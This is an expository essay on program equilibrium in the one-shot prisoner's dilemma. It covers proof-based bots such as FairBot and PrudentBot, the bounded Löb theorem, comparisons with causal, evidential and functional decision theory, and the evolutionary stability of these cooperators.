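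The work also uncovered an error by Critch, Dennis and Russell. They had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They thought it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but once k is large enough, it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects shows that "I cooperate" is false, so a short extension of it proves the conditional, and finding that proof makes the program defect. Because a proof of defection would lead to defection in this way, the bounded Löb theorem implies that such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

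### The bounded consistency problem

Twelve programs can play 78 different matches, counting matches between two copies of the same program. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

A failed search doesn't produce a proof that it failed, and such a proof can take more characters than the search allowed. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k characters that the program itself defects, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved a false statement. So it finds none and defects. "This program defects" is therefore true only because the search failed, and it has no proof of at most k characters.

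This matters whenever a program cooperates by default. CupodTrollBot defects if it proves within k characters that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will, which means proving within k characters that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails. If it finds such a proof, both get 2. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

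Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would settle the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in PA of length at most n ends in a contradiction. PA can't prove its own consistency, but for any particular n it can prove Con(n), if only by checking every possible proof up to that length. The bounded consistency problem is whether PA can prove Con(n) in only about n symbols. If DupocBot finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then PA can do this for n close to k.

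The known bounds are compatible with either answer. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) has length at least n to some positive power. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reports a better lower bound, roughly n/(log n)², for one type of proof system. In 1986, Pudlák found an upper bound polynomial in n for what *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) calls a large class of natural theories. A length of about n lies between these bounds.

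The difficulty is probably much greater when the opponent relies on stronger axioms. Pudlák conjectures that a system such as PA has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about PA+1. If so, a program that reasons in PA may need a very large length limit to prove that an opponent's search in PA+1 fails. Pudlák notes that proving this kind of conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem, so a proof is unlikely to come soon.

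Limiting proof length affects PrudentBot more than DupocBot. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and if the opponent searches for proofs, PrudentBot must prove that the opponent's search fails. The original PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this test. Duclaux and colleagues define a limited version that does both searches in one system with the same limit k. The table gives payoffs for large k, with the row program's payoff first.

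| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | open: 1, 1 or 2, 2 |
| **CupodBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | open: 0, 3 or 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | open: 1, 1 or 2, 2 | open: 3, 0 or 1, 1 | open: 1, 1 or 2, 2 |

So it remains open whether this PrudentBot cooperates even with its own copy. A natural fix is to give the DefectBot test a longer proof limit than the search for cooperation, much as the original PrudentBot gives that test a stronger proof system. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a limit polynomial in k would be enough to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot. The designer would still have to show that mutual cooperation follows.

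### Whether different designs cooperate

Two programmers who both want safe cooperation may choose different methods. Critch's 2016 work already covers many pairs of proof-based programs. Roughly, DupocBot cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse within k characters, even if that opponent is willing to cooperate.

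Another proof-based program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". It is unexploitable because, if it cooperates and the proved statement is true, the opponent cooperates too. A proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate, so a sound system contains no such proof. CIMCIC therefore avoids the loophole that makes the similar defecting program defect against everyone. Critch, Dennis and Russell prove that, for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot.

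Simulation is less closely related to these methods, and it is less obvious that a simulator and a prover can cooperate. Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note that they can. Let A be the statement that his simulator, the ε-grounded FairBot, is certain to cooperate with DupocBot.

- If there is a proof of A, DupocBot finds it and cooperates.
- If DupocBot cooperates, the simulator cooperates too, because it either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot.

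Together these give □A → A, so by Löb's theorem A is provable and both programs cooperate. The simulator behaves like a copy of whatever it plays against. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because "if I cooperate, the simulator cooperates" follows directly from the simulator's code.

These arguments require PA to prove statements involving chance. Oesterheld makes this possible by giving each program an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the simulator cooperates at once when its first three bits are all zero. A proof in PA can then treat the two cases separately, without a general theory of probability.

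The original PrudentBot would defect against the simulator, as it does against CooperateBot. The simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so no sound system can prove that it defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The simulator passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 0.95, PrudentBot cooperates with a simulator whose ε is 0.01 but defects against one whose ε is 0.1. In the second case the simulator gets 0.9 and PrudentBot gets 1.2, the same payoffs as when the simulator meets DefectBot. PrudentBot remains unexploitable because its other search is unchanged.

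With this change, DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the simulator all cooperate with one another. With the standard payoffs and ε at most 1/2, any two of them also form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 2 against any of them. Two people can therefore choose different programs from this list and still cooperate, without agreeing on a text, a programming language or a method.

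Oesterheld sets proof length aside. This matters little for DupocBot, because the bounded theorem can replace the original. He warns that it matters more for PrudentBot, and the open entries in the table support his warning.

Even with no limit on proof length, cooperation can depend on small details. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that the opponent cooperates. The program is unexploitable and cooperates with both its copy and FairBot, but PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot's test requires PA+1 to prove that the program defects against DefectBot, which PA+1 cannot do because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the test would cooperate with the program.

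## How these programs compare with causal, evidential and functional decision theory

The program game can raise two questions. One is which program a person should submit. The other is whether an agent should cooperate or defect when its opponent already has its source code. Someone can consistently give the cooperative answer to one question and not to the other.

A standard theory of rationality, causal decision theory (CDT), is enough for choosing which program to submit. Under CDT, people compare the effects of their options and hold fixed whatever the options don't affect. The submitted text affects the opponent's action, so a causal decision theorist can have good reason to submit FairBot. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) both treat program equilibria as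 ordinary Nash equilibria.

Suppose a causal decision theorist thinks the opponent has submitted CooperateBot with probability c, DefectBot with probability d, and FairBot with probability f, where these add up to 1. The expected payoffs are:

| Program submitted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2c + 2f |
| DefectBot | 3c + d + f |
| FairBot | 2c + d + 2f |
| PrudentBot | 3c + d + 2f |

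PrudentBot earns at least as much as any of the other programs whatever the probabilities are, so a causal decision theorist with these beliefs would submit it. They would choose FairBot over DefectBot if they thought FairBots were more common than CooperateBots (f > c), because FairBot then earns more.

Suppose the submitted program is a causal decision theorist that reads the opponent's text and then decides what to do. Both texts are fixed by then, so returning "cooperate" can't change what the opponent read or what it can prove. The agent therefore treats the opponent's action as settled, and defecting raises its own payoff by 1 whether the opponent cooperates or defects. It reasons this way against every opponent, so it behaves like DefectBot. FairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too, and both get 1.

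A causal agent that could rewrite itself before other programs read its source code would turn itself into something like PrudentBot, because the change would cause other programs to cooperate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this against causal decision theory because they expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency as rational.

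A causal agent might cooperate while being read in one case, when the opponent simulates it and it cannot tell whether it is playing the real game or running inside the simulation. A reader of the forum post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues raised this possibility for the ladder of simulating programs. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to being simulated and cares only about its payoff in the real game. Cooperating in the simulation causes the opponent to cooperate, which raises that payoff by 2, while defecting in the real game raises it by 1. The agent should therefore cooperate if 2s > 1 − s, or s > 1/3. With one simulated run and one real run, a natural value for s is 1/2. FairBot never runs its opponent, so a causal agent has no such reason to cooperate with it.

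### The conditional behind each theory

The main decision theories all recommend the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. They disagree about which probabilities to use. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020), each theory has its own way of constructing the hypothetical world in which the agent takes a given action.

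Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a the action under consideration. Yudkowsky and Soares give three formulas, slightly simplified here:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises E[V | act = a, x].
- Causal decision theory maximises E[V | do(act = a), x].
- Functional decision theory (FDT) maximises E[V | do(FDT(x) = a)].

An evidential decision theorist asks what to expect *given* that they take action *a*, as if they had learned of it from a news report. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's symbol "do" means that the agent imagines setting a variable and updates only what depends on it. A causal decision theorist imagines setting the physical act. A functional decision theorist imagines setting the output of the decision procedure, along with everything that depends on that output, such as the act of a copy or an accurate prediction.

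Two earlier theories are related to FDT. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would have the best results if the computation it is running returned that action, given what it has observed. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the *policy* that would have the best results, judged by the beliefs it had before observing anything. A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. "Logical decision theory" is an umbrella term for all three theories, in which agents evaluate what would follow if their procedure had a different output.

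In the program game, the observation is the opponent's text, so a policy, like a program, assigns an action to each text. An updateless agent whose text is being read faces nearly the same choice as a causal decision theorist deciding which program to submit. Yudkowsky and Soares say they too prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and that they use actions only to keep the explanation simple.

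If a player expects the opponent to take the same action with probability r, then under the standard payoffs the evidential value of cooperating is 2r and that of defecting is 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates if r is above 3/4, while a causal decision theorist defects even if r is 1. A functional decision theorist agrees with the evidential one if the two players match because they run the same procedure, but defects if the match is a statistical association that would disappear if the procedure's output changed.

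Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail case to argue that this difference matters. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is clean and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying is good news, because it means that the house is clean. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is p, people who would pay lose on average $1,000 × (1 − p) more than people who would refuse. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

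EDT and FDT can also recommend different actions in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that FairBot moves first and its opponent sees the move. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will respond by cooperating. An evidential agent that saw FairBot cooperate would defect, because it would get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. FairBot therefore can't prove that the agent will cooperate, so it defects, and the evidential agent gets 1. A functional agent considers what would follow if its procedure returned "defect" after seeing cooperation. FairBot would not have cooperated in that case, so the functional agent cooperates and gets 2.

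This has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone from a desert only if she expects that person to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that both causal and evidential agents would refuse to pay on arrival, and that the driver would therefore leave them behind.

### FairBot as a predictor

Decision theorists usually discuss these disagreements through Newcomb's problem. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential and functional decision theorists take one box, while causal decision theorists take both. David Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin is the same kind of problem.

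A match against FairBot corresponds especially closely to Newcomb's problem. FairBot's cooperation is the opaque box, worth 2 to the player, and the player's own defection is the transparent box, worth 1. FairBot fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the player will leave the transparent one. Barasz and colleagues say that the philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT proposed for Newcomb's problem helped inspire their work.

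### Four agents against four opponents

For each agent on the left, the table shows its action, its own payoff and its opponent's payoff. The FDT row assumes that the agent correctly identifies what depends on its output.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal agent** | defects: 3, 0 | defects: 1, 1 | defects: 1, 1 | defects: 1, 1 |
| **FDT agent** | defects: 3, 0 | defects: 1, 1 | cooperates: 2, 2 | cooperates: 2, 2 |
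| **FairBot** | cooperates: 2, 2 | defects: 1, 1 | cooperates: 2, 2 | cooperates: 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | defects: 3, 0 | defects: 1, 1 | cooperates: 2, 2 | cooperates: 2, 2 |

The causal agent defects in every game in its row because defecting adds 1 to its payoff when the opponent's action is held fixed. Its copy defects for the same reason. FairBot also defects, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and it can't prove this about the causal agent because it is false.

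The FDT agent has a different reason in each column:

- CooperateBot cooperates whatever the FDT agent's procedure returns, so defecting raises the agent's payoff from 2 to 3.
- DefectBot's action doesn't depend on the procedure either, and defecting raises the payoff from 0 to 1.
- A copy returns whatever the agent returns. The agent therefore compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection.
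- If the agent's calculation ends in cooperation, PA has a proof that lists its steps, and FairBot cooperates. If it ends in defection, PA has no proof of cooperation, and FairBot defects. The agent again compares 2 with 1.

The rows for FairBot and PrudentBot follow from the earlier proofs. The two rows differ only in the first column, because CooperateBot doesn't meet PrudentBot's requirement that its opponent defect against DefectBot.

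### Why FairBot is not an FDT agent

The FDT agent's row and FairBot's row differ in only one cell, but the FDT agent chooses by comparing payoffs, which appear nowhere in FairBot's code. If the payoffs changed so that each player got 2 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation, an FDT agent would defect against its copy, while two FairBots would still cooperate. FairBot follows a rule that happens to suit the prisoner's dilemma, and any maximising is done by the designer who chooses that rule.

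PrudentBot is also a fixed rule, but its extra test comes closer to checking, as an FDT agent does, whether the opponent's cooperation *depends* on what the agent does. An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot probably cooperates unconditionally. PrudentBot therefore matches the FDT agent in all four columns.

The test is only a proxy, though, and it misleads PrudentBot about some opponents. For example, a program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everyone else passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2. But this program would cooperate whether or not PrudentBot did, so an FDT agent in the same position would defect and get 3.

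PrudentBot can also be too strict. A "mirror" of an agent is a program that works out what that agent would do against it and then takes that action against every opponent. An FDT agent that meets its own mirror gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. PrudentBot defects against its own mirror and gets 1, because to cooperate it would need to prove that the mirror cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, and the mirror takes the same action against both.

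The FDT agent's cooperation makes its mirror cooperate with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. Yet the FDT agent defects against CooperateBot. If PA can verify the agent's calculation, then the mirror and CooperateBot are provably equivalent and every modal agent must treat them alike, so the FDT agent can't be a modal agent. Its choice depends on *why* the opponent cooperates, which can't be determined from a list of the opponent's actions.

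### What would follow from a different output

The FDT row assumes that an agent can work out what would happen if its decision procedure returned a different output, and nobody yet knows how to justify this in general. A decision procedure is a mathematical function. If it returns "cooperate" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so "suppose it returned defect" describes something impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible. An agent comparing actions has to consider at least one such supposition, because it can return only one of those actions.

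Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of how changing a function's output would change everything else. Their formula needs a graph of these effects, and they do not know how to construct one from observation. They argue that the problem is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true. People can also think about how others' predictions of them would change if they acted differently.

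The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, finds this inadequate in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept anything that follows from a false assumption, including a contradiction. If FDT used that kind of supposition, then "if my procedure returned defect, FairBot would cooperate" and "if my procedure returned defect, FairBot would defect" would both hold, and the agent would have no basis for choosing. FDT therefore needs a more selective kind of supposition. But if an agent gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic and also to a statement that they refute, its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability.

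Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines FDT returning a different action in this problem should hold fixed the action FDT returns in a second problem. If not, FDT could recommend an action here because of the benefits of doing something else in a different situation.

He wonders why the agent doesn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which is logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They reply that the opponent has predicted the function the agent really runs, so the agent would have to imagine the opponent predicting *that* function as if it behaved like the other one. This again requires supposing something logically impossible.

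### Maximisers that search for proofs

One way to make the idea precise is to replace "what would happen if" with what PA can prove. In the discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, a reader proposed this program, which Slepnev had already suggested elsewhere:

```
if PA proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates"
   and PA does not prove "if I defect, the opponent cooperates":
    cooperate
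else:
    defect
```

The program looks like a simple payoff maximiser. It checks what each action would lead to, and cooperates only if cooperating seems to gain it something. Against CooperateBot, PA proves both "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", so the program defects and gets 3. Against its own copy, the first conditional is trivial, because the two always act alike. For the same reason, the second amounts to "I cooperate". PA can't prove this, since the program cooperates only when one of its searches fails, and PA can never prove that a search of all its proofs fails. The program therefore cooperates with its copy and gets 2.

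The same feature prevents mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the program cooperates. No such proof exists, so FairBot defects, and the program also defects because it is unexploitable. Each gets 1, whereas PrudentBot gets 2 against FairBot. This result also follows from the theorem about rank 0 agents, because the program defects against CooperateBot and does not check how its opponent acts against a third program.

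The reader, who had also proposed the matching rule described earlier, defended the two designs under the name ADTBot. They argued that FairBot would be a CooperateBot if its axioms were inconsistent, so a rational agent should exploit it in that case, and it is unfair for FairBot to punish agents for this. Even if that is right, ADTBot earns one unit less than PrudentBot. Another commenter pointed out that two ADTBots can fail to cooperate if their proof searches have slightly different length limits.

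The claim that an FDT agent cooperates with FairBot is therefore about what the theory recommends, and this way of writing the theory as a program doesn't produce that cooperation. Reading "if" as the ordinary conditional of logic also causes another problem, because once a program can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove any claim about what would follow from taking it. This is why the program that Critch, Dennis and Russell misjudged defects against everyone.

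One early design for a timeless agent gets around some of this by comparing deals instead of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four simple rules for responding to a predicted move: always cooperate, always defect, do the same, and do the opposite. The agent works out how its opponent would play against a program that follows each rule, and picks the rule with the best result. It then checks that the opponent would play the same way against the agent itself. Against CooperateBot the best rule is to always defect, which scores 3. Against a copy of itself the best rule is to do the same, which scores 2, and Löb's theorem allows the two agents' checks to succeed together. The design needs extra conditions to ensure that the checks finish, and two such agents can fail to agree in games where they prefer different deals.

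### Schwarz's case against FDT

Schwarz's more basic objection is that FDT gives the wrong advice even if its hypotheticals make sense. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing similar will happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He objects to cooperation with a twin on similar grounds.

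He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT looks better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent is threatened, and even then the result depends on the environment, since someone might reward agents who follow causal decision theory and punish those who follow FDT.

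Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated much of this. They agree that no theory wins when someone punishes agents for the theory they use, and they limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They also defend refusing to pay as a policy whose average cost can be calculated. In their version, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can predict the victim's response will not threaten someone who would refuse, except by mistake. If mistakes happen with probability e, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, which is less than $1,000 if e is below 0.1%. An FDT agent pays if e is higher than that.

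Schwarz describes a case where FDT seems to do badly even though nobody punishes agents for following it. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would prefer a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends having children, and he has a much worse life than a causal agent would. A defender can answer that this compares him with a causal agent whose father followed FDT. If father and son both followed CDT, the father would have had no children, and the son would not exist. But this answer works only if the son should care about what would have made him exist, which Schwarz denies.

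Comparing payoffs can't settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about which payoffs to compare. Schwarz says that he considers it insane not to pay the $1, that Yudkowsky and Soares consider it irrational to pay, and that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of a fair problem.

Schwarz does accept that it is sensible to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, which is the same as asking which program to submit. Someone can therefore agree with him about blackmail and twins and still accept every result about FairBot and PrudentBot.

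His own answer to the engineer's question is to build a causal agent that cares about others. Suppose a player values the other player's payoff at w times their own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is better in both cases when w is above 1/2. This solves the twin's problem, but in the program game such an agent is a CooperateBot, and DefectBot gets 3 from it every time. To protect the agent's material payoff, an engineer would have to make its concern for others depend on how they act, and would then face the same design problem as FairBot's programmer.

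### Three players and a free rider

Timeless agents can do badly even when they know each other's code and no one disputes what they should do. In one three-player version of the dilemma, a player who defects gains 2 offspring, and a player who cooperates gives 3 offspring to each of the other two. Each player reads the others' code and wants only to have as many offspring of its own as possible. Offspring inherit their parent's decision theory.

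If all three players are timeless agents, they cooperate and get 6 each. If one of them is a DefectBot, the two timeless agents get 3 each by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so they still cooperate. The DefectBot gets 3 from each of them and 2 from its own defection, for a total of 8. A timeless agent playing against two DefectBots defects.

| The other two players | Timeless agent gets | DefectBot gets |
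|---|---|---|
| Two timeless agents | 6 | 8 |
| One timeless agent and one DefectBot | 3 | 2 |
| Two DefectBots | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a large population contains only timeless agents and DefectBots, and let p be the share of timeless agents. A timeless agent has 2 + 2p + 2p² offspring on average, and a DefectBot has 2 + 6p². The timeless agents' share grows when p is below 1/2 and shrinks when p is above it, so the population settles at an even split. Both types then average 3.5 offspring, while timeless agents on their own would average 6. If defecting is worth 200 and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others, DefectBots end up outnumbering timeless agents 100 to 1.

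In the two-player game, an agent that recognises a DefectBot can defect against it. Here the timeless agents also recognise the DefectBot, but neither can help the other without helping the DefectBot too.

CliqueBots, which in this game cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots, do better. If c is their share of the population and t is the share of timeless agents, a CliqueBot averages 2 + 4c² + 6t² offspring. That is 4c² more than a DefectBot, so the DefectBots gradually disappear. CliqueBots then have more offspring than timeless agents, whatever the mix of the two, and take over.

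Readers who worked on this puzzle concluded that the timeless agents had not made a mistake by their own standard. Each agent's goal was to have as many immediate offspring as possible, and in a match with one other timeless agent and a DefectBot, cooperating yields 3 offspring instead of 2. Judging the agents by their share of the population holds them to a goal they didn't have. It also turns the prisoner's dilemma into a zero-sum game.

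If the agents cared about all their later descendants, they would have a reason to refuse cooperation whenever a DefectBot was present, because its offspring would exploit theirs. They would then act much like CliqueBots, except that they would do better in a match with a CooperateBot. Two timeless agents would cooperate there and get 6 each, while two CliqueBots would defect and get 5 each.

One reader added that no program can beat every population, since two CliqueBots with different source code can each resist invasion by the other when they make up the population. Another doubted that anyone had specified timeless decision theory well enough to say what its agents would do in general. The puzzle avoids that problem because its timeless agents are alike and face symmetrical choices, so Hofstadter's superrationality is enough to predict their behaviour.

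## The argument that proof-based cooperators would not last under evolution

In the three-player puzzle, CliqueBots took over because they cooperated only with each other. A commenter on LaVictoire's 2013 announcement argued that FairBots and PrudentBots would not survive evolution, even in the ordinary two-player game, because they cooperate with many other programs. On this argument, a population of them would slowly fill up with programs that are easy to exploit, and defectors would then spread.

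In the evolutionary version of the program game, programs are copied rather than chosen by players. Programs in a population meet in random pairs and play once, with full access to each other's code. Those that earn more leave more copies, and copying errors produce mutants. The objection is about whether proof-based cooperators would last once common, though part of the answer depends on how easily they arise.

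### Stability, selection and drift

Write E(x, y) for the payoff that x gets against y. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y:

- E(x, x) ≥ E(y, x), and
- if these two payoffs are equal, then E(x, y) > E(y, y).

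A rare mutant meets x almost every time, so the first comparison usually determines whether the mutant spreads. If the mutant and x tie there, the result depends on the rare meetings with other mutants. A mutant that ties on both comparisons has no advantage or disadvantage, so selection does not remove it.

The replicator dynamics describe selection in a very large population. If type i has share xᵢ and average payoff πᵢ, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

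dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a model in which a type's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. Given a table of three program types' average payoffs against each other, the model is used to predict which types would survive in the long run. It leaves out chance and mutation, so a type that starts with no members never appears, and two types that always earn the same stay in the same ratio.

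Real populations are finite, so the shares of two equally successful types change at random, which is called neutral drift. Suppose one mutant appears in a population of N programs and always earns the same as the rest. Every program is then equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population, so the mutant's descendants take over with probability 1/N. They reach half the population at some point with probability 2/N.

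### The objection

The commenter starts with a population of identical CliqueBots. Every mutant has a different text, so the CliqueBots defect against it and it dies out. FairBots have no such protection, and the commenter expects the following:

1. Some FairBots mutate into CooperateBots, and the other FairBots go on cooperating with them.
2. Nothing removes the CooperateBots, so they accumulate.
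3. Once CooperateBots are common enough, DefectBots spread by exploiting them, even though the remaining FairBots defect against DefectBots.
4. The population ends in universal defection, which is stable.

The commenter thinks starting with PrudentBots would not help, because they can mutate back into FairBots and don't punish most kinds of exploitable programs. The population could avoid universal defection only if it happened to turn into a clique.

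Biologists who study reputation have found the same pattern. In their models, "discriminators" help only those with a good reputation. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* describes a scoring rule under which a population drifts along a line of equilibria until it nears an unstable point, after which defectors take over. Under another rule, observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged when the recipient has a bad one. Discriminators then always do better than unconditional cooperators, who disappear, so there is no line of equilibria for the population to drift along.

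*Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* models a public goods game linked to a second game in which players decide whom to help. Some strategies resist direct invasion by defectors but eventually lose to them, because intermediate strategies that still cooperate in the public goods game spread first. Players have to judge each other on their behaviour in both games to keep defectors out.

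Tit for tat has the same weakness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Howard describes it as evolutionarily stable, meaning that any small invading group does worse than the rest of the population. This claim is too strong, because in a population that plays tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns exactly as much as everyone else.

These parallels make the objection plausible, but the commenter gives no payoffs and does not calculate how common the CooperateBots would have to become through drift. The calculations below are new, use the standard payoffs, and assume that reading code does not reduce a program's payoff.

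### CliqueBots and harmless mutations

The commenter is right about CliqueBot. It gets 2 against a copy of itself, and any mutant gets at most 1 against it, so CliqueBot satisfies the first condition strictly. If mutants of any one type make up a share ε of the population, a CliqueBot earns at least 2 − ε on average and a mutant at most 1 + ε. The CliqueBots therefore do better as long as ε is below one half.

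However, CliqueBots resist every change, including harmless and useful ones. A copying error that adds one space to both CliqueBot's instructions and the stored copy of them produces a mutant that earns about 1, while the old CliqueBots earn about 2. If the error adds the space only to the instructions, the mutant gets 0 from the old CliqueBots, because it still reconstructs the old text from the stored copy and so cooperates with them.

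Nakayama shows how a program can tolerate some of these changes. His kin-recognition program cooperates with any program that shares a common ancestor with it. A program's descendants could be, for example, all the versions made by adding redundant instructions, but the definition of descendants must let a program check in a finite number of steps whether two texts are related. Nakayama calls the relatives collectively stable because they all cooperate with one another and an outsider gets a payoff of at most 1 from any of them. Their texts can drift within the family without disrupting cooperation because they all follow the same rule.

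No such family can include every program that behaves the same way, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same. Nakayama proves that for every kin-recognition program there is an outsider with exactly the same behaviour. It cooperates with all the relatives, but they all defect against it. The CliqueBot mutant with one extra space in its instructions is a simple example.

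A clique's internal stability also doesn't help it coexist with other cliques. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots with different texts to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Members of a clique with population share s earn 2 against each other and 1 against everyone else, for an average of 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s. The largest clique therefore grows fastest and eventually eliminates the others. It then keeps out every newcomer, including a PrudentBot that would have cooperated.

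### FairBots and CooperateBots

FairBot is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. FairBot and CooperateBot each get 2 against the other and 2 against their own copies. They therefore tie whether the opponent is FairBot or CooperateBot, so step 1 of the objection holds.

Yet no single mutant can beat FairBot. FairBot is unexploitable, so an opponent gets at most 2 from it, and gets 2 only through mutual cooperation. FairBot then also gets 2, at least as much as the opponent can average against its own copy. For defectors to spread, a harmless mutant must first become common and a second mutant must then exploit it.

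Let c, d and f be the shares of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots. These shares replace the probabilities in the causal decision theorist's calculation, so a CooperateBot's average payoff is 2c + 2f, a DefectBot's is 3c + d + f, and a FairBot's is 2c + d + 2f.

A DefectBot earns c − f more than a FairBot, where c and f are the shares of CooperateBots and FairBots in the population. When DefectBots are rare, c + f is almost 1, so they spread only if CooperateBots make up more than half the population. With other payoffs, this threshold is (R − P)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection.

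Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which make this threshold two-thirds. They find that in every fully cooperative equilibrium among their eight programs, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. At that minimum, there can be six CooperateBots and two copies of a program called TitForTatBot for every DupocBot. DupocBot can be this rare because TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot. All three programs cooperate with one another, so selection does not change their shares.

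Crossing the threshold doesn't lead to permanent defection as long as some FairBots remain. FairBots earn d more than CooperateBots, because they get 1 instead of 0 from each DefectBot. Their advantage over the population average is

c × d + d × (f − c) = d × f,

which is never negative. In the replicator dynamics, the share of FairBots therefore never falls, however many DefectBots there are. The DefectBots eliminate the CooperateBots they depend on, and then lose to the FairBots. Here is what happens in a population that starts with 90% CooperateBots, 10% FairBots and a trace of DefectBots:

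| Stage | CooperateBots | DefectBots | FairBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | trace | 10% |
| CooperateBots and FairBots are equally common | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| DefectBots reach their peak | 3% | 81% | 16% |
| End | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |

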